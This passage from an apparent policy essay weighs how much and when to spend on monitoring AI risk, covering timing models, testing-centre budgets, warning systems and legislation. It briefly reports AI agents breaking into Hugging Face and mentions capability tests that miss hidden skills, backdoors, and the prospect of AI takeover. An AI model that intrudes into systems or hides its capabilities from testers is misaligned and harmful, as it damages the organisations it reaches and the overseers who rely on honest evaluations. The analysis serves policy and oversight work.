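Equipment that people use every day is the hardest to cut, because someone complains at once when it stops. Archer and colleagues describe an integrated system in Burkina Faso that tracks several diseases for about one US cent per person. An evaluation linked it to fewer meningitis cases and deaths. Staff who report meningitis can also report a disease they have never seen before. Wastewater sites likewise track influenza every winter, and in 2022 samples from London sewers contained poliovirus, which led to a booster campaign for children.

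The drawback of relying on everyday users is that they pay for what they need now. A city that buys wastewater tests for influenza has little reason to pay for metagenomic sequencing, which is most valuable when a new virus appears. But once the city has paid for the samplers and couriers, searching some of the same samples for unfamiliar viruses costs much less than building a separate system. A national government can pay for that extra search through a protected multi-year fund and leave the rest of the bill to the users who would notice within a week if routine testing stopped.

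## When should money be spent if no one knows when the threat will arrive?

Even when a fund is protected, its managers have to decide how fast to spend it. If they spend slowly, the threat may arrive while most of the money is unspent, but if they spend quickly, they may buy the wrong things and have little left once somebody knows what to buy. River authorities can look up how often their river has flooded, but nobody has a similar record for dangerous AI, and most of the work on this timing question has been about AI.

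That work was usually about when to pay for research on making advanced AI safe. Monitoring is slightly different because it can also show a funder when to pay for everything else.

### Growth first, direct work later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on dangers that could end humanity. He thinks that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Her choice was reasonable, but she would have achieved more by doing the work later.

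Some kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should change course as soon as possible. Training is useful for longer at the start of a career than at the end. Recruiting can grow exponentially for a while because some recruits recruit others, and Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

He was less sure about tasks that have to happen in sequence. Some research may be like a skyscraper, where builders can't start the tenth floor before the ninth. That is a reason to begin early, but he couldn't say how many years early.

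Ord concluded that people should mostly start by setting a direction, improving their skills and building the movement, and leave most research on specific dangers for later decades. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction had ten times the value of the same work done later. If these guesses are even roughly right, the order of the work matters more than most differences in how well people do it.

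Ord makes an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or which parts of it to focus on, because it helps set the direction of later work. Much monitoring does this. But a test for one particular danger is also specific work, and may turn out to measure the wrong thing. His argument therefore favours spending early on people who know how to test AI systems, and being more careful about building a large set of tests for a danger that nobody understands yet.

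The argument also depended on having a lot of time. Ord assumed that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away, and twelve of those years have now passed. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Summarising an interview with Ord in August 2026, Wiblin writes that Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038, and that Ord can't rule out its arrival within nine months.

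Ord's 80% range, which is 3 to 100 years according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*, is much more informative than his median. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, he argues that nobody has enough evidence to narrow the date down, and that people should plan a portfolio of work around that uncertainty. Governments should hedge against early arrival while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. A planner who prepares for a single date will probably be wrong, and choosing 2038 would not improve the odds much.

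### The case for waiting

Nearsightedness can also support a more radical conclusion, that most of the money should stay invested for now. People will know more later, and a dollar invested today will buy more then. If a threat gives clear notice, a funder can wait for the notice and then spend heavily on the right things. On this view, the only good reason to work on AI risk far ahead is the possibility of "foom", in which one AI system outgrows all the others so fast that nobody sees trouble coming.

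Whether to spend now or wait depends on the fund's investment return, the chance that the threat arrives, and how much better the money could be spent later. Suppose a fund earns 3% a year after inflation, and the threat has a 2% chance of arriving each year, after which the money is useless. A dollar saved for a year is then worth 1.03 × 0.98, or about $1.01, so waiting is only slightly better than spending now. If the yearly chance is 5%, the saved dollar is worth about 98 cents, and the fund should spend it now. But if a year's progress in understanding lets each dollar achieve 10% more, the saved dollar is worth about $1.08 even at the higher risk, and waiting is better again.

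A reliable warning helps the saver even more, so waiting depends on somebody keeping watch, just as mobilisation does. Defenders of waiting accept that a few people should track the problem and warn everyone else if they see it coming soon. They distrust calls for much more than that, because people who work on a problem nearly always think it deserves more money. That's a fair point about experts in general, but a funder can't use it to judge whether these particular experts are wrong.

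Waiting also assumes that money can replace time, which critics doubt. Fifty ordinary physicists could not have done Einstein's work, and having fifty Einsteins would not have made it go fifty times as fast. One rough guess about software is that output rises with the logarithm of the number of programmers, so going from 10 to 100 programmers only doubles it. If people who know the subject are scarce, a funder who saves money for ten years will then have to compete with everyone else for the same few candidates.

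People also disagree about what counts as a warning. Those who want to wait think the signs will be clear enough to act on, while critics suspect that signs worth acting on have already appeared. Anyone who plans to wait should therefore decide in advance which signs will trigger spending, as aid agencies do for floods.

### Why an unlikely early arrival deserves extra weight

Suppose a threat is equally likely to arrive suddenly or slowly, and a slow arrival would attract ten times as much money once people saw it coming. Today's funders should then concentrate on the sudden case, because later funders can prepare for the slow one. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) expresses this kind of reasoning as a formula.

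He starts with a problem of unknown difficulty. It might take ten years of one researcher's time, or a thousand, or a hundred thousand, and nobody knows even roughly which. In that case, going from 10 researcher-years to 20 should raise the chance of success by about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The chance of success therefore rises roughly in line with the logarithm of total effort, x:

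chance of success = a + k·ln(x)

Here a and k are constants. The value of one more unit of effort is the slope of that curve, k/x. If people will put 100 researcher-years into a problem before the deadline, an extra researcher-year adds ten times as much as it would if they put in 1,000.

An early threat leaves less time for work, so x is smaller and each extra unit matters more. Cotton-Barratt compared advanced AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with its arrival 20 to 70 years away (L, for later). The value of work on the first relative to work on the second is:

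v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The first ratio compares how likely the two arrival times are. The second compares how relevant today's work would be in each case, since people have a better idea of what would help if AI comes soon. The third compares the total effort each problem will get before its deadline. He based the values on guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

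| Ratio | Number of guesses | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival, soon to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort by the deadline, later to soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Effort up to 2015, later to soon | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on later arrival, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. This advantage would shrink as people acted on it, and would disappear once the expected effort on later arrival was only about three times the effort on early arrival, instead of ten times.

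This model assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt didn't believe that, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption, in which work attracts more work. If somebody raises the total done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been at every later date. A 1% increase adds the same amount to the logarithm whether the total is large or small, so the deadline no longer matters. What matters is how little people have done so far, because one unit of work is a larger share of a small total:

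v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Here h is the effort up to the present. The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on later arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the models, and leaned weakly towards doing more about early arrival.

The inputs are a few guesses from 2015, mostly made without discussion, by people who knew each other. The ratio in the first model ranges from about 0.12 with every guess at its lowest to about 150 with every guess at its highest. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He was more confident that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other, so a really good opportunity in either is probably better than an ordinary one in the other.

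The first ratio has probably risen a lot since then. His early period ends in 2035, and somebody with Ord's 2038 median and very wide range would now put the ratio of the two chances much closer to 1 than to 0.22. That would favour early arrival more strongly, but the other guesses are also out of date because far more people now work on AI risk.

Cotton-Barratt also expected people to neglect early arrival because they hate to look silly. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, then in most of the cases where it doesn't, the chance will seem in hindsight to have been practically zero. It's hard to ask somebody to give twenty years of their career to a danger that will probably look imaginary afterwards. But he also thought that if people who prepare for early arrival sound too certain of it, nobody may listen to them when the threat does come.

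Preparing for an early threat and preparing for a later one conflict less in monitoring than in research. A team that starts testing AI systems now will be in place if the threat arrives early, and its members can train the larger team needed if it arrives later. The formula treats the two kinds of preparation as separate, so it probably understates the value of work that serves both.

### Spending with a fire alarm

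A 2022 spending model combines an uncertain arrival date, interest and diminishing returns. In the model, a single funder with about $4 billion for reducing AI risk decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over the companies building AI. Unspent money earns a return that starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%.

Research loses about 3% of its value a year. Influence loses half its value in a little under three years, because new companies appear and old contacts matter less, and it gets more expensive as other people compete for it. Together, research and influence determine how well prepared the world is. The chance that advanced AI turns out safe rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation does almost nothing, a moderate amount helps a great deal, and beyond that the gains flatten out. The model computes the spending schedule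 that gives the best chance of success, averaged over all the dates when AI might arrive.

The best schedule spends at least 5% of the capital each year, and up to 35%, compared with an estimated 3% at most that funders were actually spending. The 35% applies if the median arrival date is 2030 and the problem is hard. If the median is 2050 and the problem is hard, it is about 5%. (With more time, a funder facing a hard problem does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.)

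The best schedule generally did only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's interest, so a funder who is unsure about the model could follow a simple rule without losing much. When nearly all the model's inputs varied at random, the best fixed rule was to spend 4% to 6% a year.

The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a moment shortly before advanced AI arrives when the funder learns the date and can spend what is left. When the alarm came six months ahead and the funder spent 10% of its money in that time, the outcome was 36% better than with no alarm. When it came a year ahead and the funder spent 20%, the outcome was 56% better. Having an alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it, which surprised the model's builders.

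These returns on monitoring would be very large if they were reliable. One reason to doubt them is that the alarm in the model is free, never sounds by mistake and gives the date with certainty. No warning system described so far comes close to meeting those conditions.

The other problem is an error, which an economist found when he reviewed the model. The effect of spending depends on the amount raised to a power, and the power is 0.3 for research before the alarm but 0.05 after it. The comparison between the two then depends on the unit of money. Suppose the funder spends $100 million:

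| Unit | Effect before the alarm | Effect after the alarm | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 251 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Millions of dollars | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The model raises spending to a different power before and after the alarm, so its results depend on the unit of money. With spending measured in dollars, $100 million is nearly worthless after the alarm, but in billions it is more useful than before. The model's builders replied that they had worked in millions, which at least made money less useful after the alarm, as they intended, and that their main results assumed no spending after the alarm. They planned to switch to the same power for both periods and multiply by a constant.

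The reply supports the 5% to 35% figures, but it also shows that they leave out spending after the alarm. The model therefore covers only incremental preparedness. A funder can't use its main results to decide how much to keep for mobilisation, because they assume that mobilisation never happens.

The reviewer thought the mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable in any case. He also questioned the assumption of a single funder. Finding the best spending schedule is a difficult but ordinary calculation when one funder controls all the money, but when there are several, each will adjust to what the others do. For example, a patient funder may save more because it expects impatient ones to spend early. The builders thought a single funder was a good enough approximation, since people who fund work on AI risk share the same goal.

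One risk of saving, not emphasised in the model, is that the money may be lost before it is spent. More than half of the sympathetic donors' wealth in the model's starting figures belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022.

### How much is it worth spending in total?

A schedule divides up a budget but doesn't show how large it should be. Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, approached that question using the figures American officials use for road safety and pollution.

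US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, a person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies somewhere in the next 20 years, that's $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. This estimate includes only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any particular view about future generations.

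Six per cent of GDP would be a fair price for removing the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. Jones built a model in which the risk falls as spending rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. In his baseline, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that chance. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Even with such poor returns, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

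The result depends heavily on how well spending works. In the model, any spending is worthwhile only if, roughly:

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is the value of removing that risk, in years of GDP per person. In the baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If ξ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the best level of spending is still above 5% of GDP. If ξ falls below about 0.17, the best level is zero.

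Nobody knows ξ to anything like that accuracy. Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing ξ and four other inputs at random from wide ranges. The average of the best spending levels was 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs, though, the best level was zero, and in the rest it averaged about 12%. The 8.1% is therefore a blend of two very different answers and would be the wrong amount in most of the runs. (The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, gives "above 8 per cent" as the baseline result, but it is the average of the simulations.)

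When the best level of spending could be anywhere from nothing to an eighth of the economy, information is valuable, and a government could get some by trying several kinds of safety work on a small scale. Jones's model doesn't allow for this, because its government chooses one level of spending and doesn't learn as it goes.

The date matters much less in his model than effectiveness does. The best level of spending is 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger comes in 5 years and 10.2% if it comes in 20. However, the model assumes the date is known in advance, so these figures can't measure the losses from being surprised.

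The zeros also come partly from the shape of the curve. In the baseline, the effect of an extra dollar halves only when spending reaches 10% of GDP a year, so the first billion dollars achieves little more than the hundredth billion. If the first billion isn't worth spending, the optimum is therefore to spend nothing. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithm, the benefit of extra work, k/x, is very large when hardly anybody has done any. His curve seems more realistic for small budgets, because people presumably start with the cheapest and most useful projects. It supports spending a modest amount first even where the optimum in Jones's model is zero, and it gives less support for spending 15% of GDP.

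In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. He then asked how to spend it effectively, and listed slowing down, safety research and a focus on narrower kinds of AI as possibilities. That question is harder than justifying the amount, and a government should have at least a partial answer before it sets aside $100 billion.

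### Would later warnings have brought the money anyway?

All of these calculations assume that early spending adds to what other people will do. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) challenges that assumption by comparing safety effort to heating controlled by a thermostat. Alarming incidents make companies and governments put in more effort, which reduces incidents, and people then relax. Early safety work also reduces incidents, so whoever pays for it may only be replacing effort that those incidents would have prompted.

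The post was written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in frightened other companies into taking security more seriously. The post argues that work to reduce warning signs could even be slightly harmful, because a serious but limited incident, or warning shot, might lead to a treaty, and safety work that prevents the incident also prevents the treaty.

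An invented example shows how the displacement works. Suppose there would be 100 incidents a year with no safety effort, and each unit of effort prevents one. Half of all incidents become public, and companies and governments respond to each public one with two units of effort. The numbers settle at 50 incidents and 50 units of effort. Now a charity can do one of two things, or a company can do a third:

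| What changes | Incidents a year | Public incidents | Effort by companies and governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| A charity adds 10 units of safety work | 45 | 22.5 | 45 |
| A charity pays for monitoring that makes 75% of incidents public | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| A company's private monitoring cuts the public share to 40% | 56 | 22 | 44 |

Half of the charity's safety work is offset because others do 5 units less. Monitoring prevents no incidents directly, but it makes more of them visible. Others respond with 10 more units of effort, and incidents fall further than they did with the safety work. The objection therefore doesn't apply to monitoring that makes problems public. If anything, it supports moving money from ordinary safety work to monitoring.

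In the last row, a company finds problems early, fixes the embarrassing part and tells nobody, so the public sees fewer incidents and demands less. The row slightly understates the benefit of this, because problems caught early usually do less damage. The post also notes that tests that demonstrate bad behaviour raise awareness but can catch a problem before it grows into a strong warning sign. A funder can avoid most of this problem by paying only for monitoring whose results reach people outside the company.

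The thermostat is also less dependable than the table suggests. The post concedes that the response can be late, uneven, too small or too large. The thermostat stops working once AI systems are able to take over, because the next failure might then leave nobody able to respond. A funder who relies on later warnings is betting that a frightening but survivable incident comes first, that leaders act on it, and that there is still time to train the people needed. Generals and ministers have often failed to act even on good warnings.

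Safety work can also change how much risk developers choose to take. *Notes on risk compensation* examines a simple model in which an AI company weighs the benefits of a more powerful system against the chance of a catastrophe. When outsiders make AI safer, the company has reason to build something more powerful. If its staff think that life without AI is better than a catastrophe, as most people would, the added risk can more than cancel the safety gain. Similarly, if aircraft were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are today.

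The effect is strong only if companies are holding back a lot for safety. The post expressed doubt that they were, but suggested they might hold back more as the systems became more dangerous. It treated tests that reveal a risk as a separate case, because showing a company that it has underestimated a danger gives it a reason to be more careful.

Monitoring can still backfire if it gives false reassurance. When a system passes a dangerous-capability test, the company may release it instead of holding it back, which is a mistake if the testers missed something. Early monitoring budgets should therefore include money for checking the tests, for instance by paying a second team to try to draw out dangerous skills the first team missed.

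## What does AI monitoring capacity consist of, and who pays for it?

Most of a flood-warning budget goes to gauges, sirens and the people who run them. The equivalents for AI are less familiar, and each misses something that another can detect.

| Part | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Dangerous skills in a particular model, ideally before release | Skills that nobody wrote a test for, or that testers failed to draw out |
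| Tracking of trends and computing power | Who is about to train a larger model, and how fast scores are rising | Gains from better methods that need no extra computing power |
| Incident reporting | Harm and near misses in real use | Anything that hasn't gone wrong yet |
| Whistleblower channels | Risks that a company keeps to itself | Risks that its staff haven't noticed or dare not report |
| Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models | Mistakes and gaps in a company's own tests | Models that the company doesn't share with them |
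| A route from finding to responsible agency | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself, but the other five are of little use without it |

The parts also differ in how much warning they give. Orders for chips and electricity can show months ahead that a developer plans a larger model, but not what the model will be able to do. Tests of a finished model reveal much more about the danger but may leave only weeks to act on it. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong.

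Testing an AI model well takes a lot of labour. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software that testers build around it, so they have to experiment to find out the most it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty.

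Getting warnings to a responsible agency costs little by comparison, but governments neglect it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US critical infrastructure against cyberattack, was presumably among the first that needed to know about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Whatever warning the tests had provided, CISA still had no access to the model weeks after its release, according to IFP.

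### The early-warning system proposed to Congress

The Federation of American Scientists published a plan for such a route in June 2024. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, borrowed the idea from computer security, where researchers who discover a flaw often report it privately so that somebody can repair it before criminals find out. Their system has finders, who discover a dangerous capability, coordinators, who sort the reports, and defenders, who do something about it. It would work like this:

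1. A finder notices that a model can do something dangerous, such as help to design a biological weapon. The finder could be a company employee, a government tester, a contractor or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a new office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to report their test results. Anyone else could report voluntarily.
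3. The office decides how serious the report is and sends it to a working group for that kind of danger. An agency with the right expertise leads each group, so the Department of Energy, which looks after American nuclear weapons, would take nuclear risks.
4. The working group checks whether the threat is real and draws up a plan.
5. The defenders act. The developer might restrict access to the model, the government might tighten export controls, and companies might use the same capability for defence, for instance to find and repair their own weaknesses.
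6. If hundreds or thousands of lives are at risk, the president and the National Security Council take over.

Kraprayoon and colleagues estimate that the new office would cost $8 million a year, based on what CISA spends on managing software vulnerabilities. Fifteen staff at $400,000 each account for $6 million, reporting systems for $1.5 million, and outreach and training for the remaining $500,000. The office would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, or roughly 7 to 67 per staff member.

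That is cheap, partly because it covers only the coordinator. The estimate includes no money for the working groups, which would have to verify threats and plan the response. In Kerr County, too, the first purchase was easier to price than the response.

The plan combines the incremental and mobilisation models. Kraprayoon and colleagues were not immediately concerned that the AI models of 2024 could meaningfully help attackers, so they proposed a lean "fire alarm" that Congress could expand into continuous monitoring once the evidence was more concrete. They didn't define how concrete it had to be. The American officers had a similar problem when they spent 90 minutes trying and failing to define unambiguous warning.

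They planned for the office to build on reports that companies already owed the government under a 2023 order by President Biden. They did warn that the next administration might overturn the order, and their fallback was voluntary information-sharing agreements with the companies. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### What a national testing centre costs

The main American body for testing advanced AI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed twice, while its budget has changed less often. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

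In May 2026 IFP estimated what the centre would need to do everything that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had asked of it. These are the main figures in the debate:

| Millions of dollars a year | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| 10 | What Congress appropriated for 2026 |
| 15 | What the centre had available in 2026, including half of a two-year $10 million loan |
| 20 | What a House bill to make the centre permanent would provide |
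| 26 | IFP's estimate for a "limited" centre |
| 27 | The administration's request for 2027 |
| 84 | IFP's estimate for an "equipped" centre |
| about 100 | What the House bill's sponsor thinks it will eventually need |

The limited centre would write basic standards and run its core tests on new American and foreign models. These tests would check for hacking skills, hidden backdoors and the ability to help with biological and other weapons. The equipped centre would run more tests more often, work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects, and help set up a network through which banks and utilities could report AI-enabled attacks and warn each other.

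IFP splits the $84 million into four kinds of work, plus support costs that it gives as percentages. If the four lines consist entirely of staff costs, the percentages imply roughly this:

| Cost line | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring the field and running the tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
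| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Leaders and support staff | about 13 |
| Overhead, at 10% of staff costs | about 6.5 |
| Contractors and grants, at 10% of staff and overhead | about 7 |
| Computing power, at 8% of staff and overhead | about 5.5 |

The total depends mostly on the assumed cost per employee. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover other expenses, which gives about $350,000 each. At that rate, the equipped centre would employ about 185 people. The institute concedes that the flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, though those errors may roughly cancel out.

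Two other assumptions look optimistic, and if either is wrong, $84 million is too low. The institute expects most tests to run for many years before they need major updates, freeing the engineers who built them for other work. That may hold for some tests, but many well-known ones have become too easy for AI models within a year or two. The institute also assumes that $5.5 million will buy enough computing power, which is not much for a centre that intends to test every important model repeatedly on long tasks.

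IFP is arguing for the increase, so its case needs the same scrutiny as a telescope builder's. It points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter, which shows that the country can afford the centre but not that it's worth the money. As with the asteroid telescopes, the useful comparison is between the extra cost and the extra benefit. The limited centre would do the most important testing for $26 million, and IFP doesn't estimate how much harm the other $58 million would avert. I can't estimate that fairly either, but more frequent tests and a working link to banks and utilities are probably worth more for early warning than a larger presence on international standards committees.

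### What Congress has provided

For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to the budget news service Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the $10 million was the same amount as in the two previous years.

The 2027 budget request would add $16 million and 34 AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that July. The administration wrote the request before the release of Claude Mythos. It also proposed cutting NIST's total budget by more than half, largely by dropping one-off projects and a programme for small manufacturers. The cuts weaken one of IFP's suggestions, to move money to the centre from NIST's laboratories. The account that funds the laboratories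 would fall from $1.25 billion to $729 million, and their directors would presumably object to the transfer.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill, offered an amendment to raise the amount in the bill from $20 million a year to $100 million. He withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

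By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a final budget for 2027. A Senate committee had published a draft bill covering NIST on 12 November (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026), but in late November the full Senate had yet to pass any of the year's twelve regular spending bills (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). A stopgap law kept most agencies at roughly their 2026 funding until 11 December, and the White House had asked for another to last until 31 March. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026) lists some of the programmes the White House wanted exceptions for, including a moon programme, submarines and a new battleship, but the list doesn't include AI testing.

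Stopgap funding holds back an agency that is meant to grow, though it does little harm to one that plans to repeat last year's work. The centre's loan covered only 2025 and 2026. Unless somebody replaces that money, the centre could start 2027 with about $10 million a year, a third less than IFP counted for 2026.

The U.S. AI safety centre lacks stable leadership as well as money. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November, the head of NIST was also running the centre, which had stopped publishing its research.

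### Britain, the companies and the donors

The Associated Press puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The British institute's website has listed funding of £66 million a year, which is roughly consistent with that ratio, and more than 100 technical staff.

IFP's equipped centre would therefore cost about as much as the British one. This is weaker support for the $84 million than it seems, because IFP used British staffing levels to check its estimates. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing AI as Britain does, which looks too high. The US federal budget is about four times total British public spending, so the same share would be closer to $350 million, unless IFP also counted something else, such as the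 British institute's access to government supercomputers.

AI companies pay for most tests of their own models. Some outside evaluators depend on donations, including METR, a California non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Donors can start and stop funding faster than Congress can, but neither they nor METR can make a company hand over a model for testing.

### What the rules require

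American federal rules don't require companies to give the government their AI models. President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 directing agencies to create a voluntary framework, under which developers can give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out using the framework for compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

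A bill from November 2026 would make the reviews compulsory. Under the American AI Security Act, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before its release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review it, with a possible extension of 30 more, and a company could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could go ahead anyway. This protects companies from bureaucratic delays, but an agency without the budget for enough testers would approve dangerous models by default.

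Another bill, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board could recommend changes but not enforce them. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and it isn't clear what they will do about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the states may move faster.

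Since January 2026, California law has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for them. Developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

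The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. Few other AI warning systems give outside experts a direct way to alert someone with the authority to act.

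Xi Jinping told the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that the country should build systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. This is close to the UN's list of what a warning system needs. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Neither Xi's remarks nor the law specifies how much money goes to this work or how much of what officials find will reach anyone abroad.

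### Objections to public monitoring

To pay for itself, an $84 million centre would need to cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the objection some people make to its cost in dollars is hard to defend. The shortage of people is a better objection. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people who can test AI models could easily earn more at a company. He hopes to recruit them for short "tours of duty". Every expert the government hires is also one fewer at a company or a non-profit, where some would have done similar work.

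One complaint is that public testers duplicate what companies already do. IFP largely accepts this for general skills, which companies test well, and assigns few staff to them. But a company can't easily test whether its model can provide useful information about nuclear weapons, because the people who could judge the answers work with secret information. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the compulsory-review bill, argues that private testing organisations have the same problem, since they lack security clearances. An American company also has little reason to publish a careful study of a Chinese rival's weaknesses. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* mentions that the centre published one on DeepSeek in 2025. Some duplication is also useful, because a second team may draw out a skill that the first one missed.

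Companies worry about leaks, and everyone else should too, because a report that explains how a model helps to make a weapon could help somebody make one. Kraprayoon and colleagues propose leaving a model's design, training data and training methods out of the reports, and sharing some other details only with the coordinating office or the head of a working group. This protects trade secrets fairly well but dangerous findings less well, because defenders need enough detail to prepare a defence, and each additional defender who receives it could leak it.

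Capture is harder to prevent, because the pressure can come from industry or from politicians. While access is voluntary, testers who embarrass a company may not see its next model. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the American centre received an informal request in 2026 to report to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Canada's outbreak-warning network is a discouraging precedent, because its alerts almost stopped once they needed approval from senior managers. Publishing results on a fixed date, with only the dangerous details removed, would make similar interference easier to notice.

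The last objection is that monitoring is a pretext for regulation. Kraprayoon and colleagues reply that their plan places no restrictions on how companies conduct their activities, and that only a few large companies would have to report. Both points are true, but they don't quite answer the objection. Officials who learn that a model is dangerous will want the power to act, and the compulsory-review bill, introduced five months after an order that ruled out licensing, shows how quickly some legislators want to take that step. A supporter of monitoring can't honestly promise that it will never lead to rules, because a warning that nobody may act on is useless. A legislature can, however, put the testers in a body that doesn't regulate, such as NIST, and require a separate legislative vote on any new restriction.

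## Would monitoring give enough time to act on a jump in AI capability?

By spring 2026, government testers had been measuring the trend in AI models' hacking ability for months. Two new models that spring were much better at hacking than the trend had implied, so the episode is a good test of whether monitoring gives enough time to act.

The measurements came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its testers give a model tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system, and estimate how long each task would take a human expert. They work out how long a task can be before the model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the limit was about 16 minutes.

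AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of these tasks doubled every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. It then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which substantially exceeded both trends, and couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

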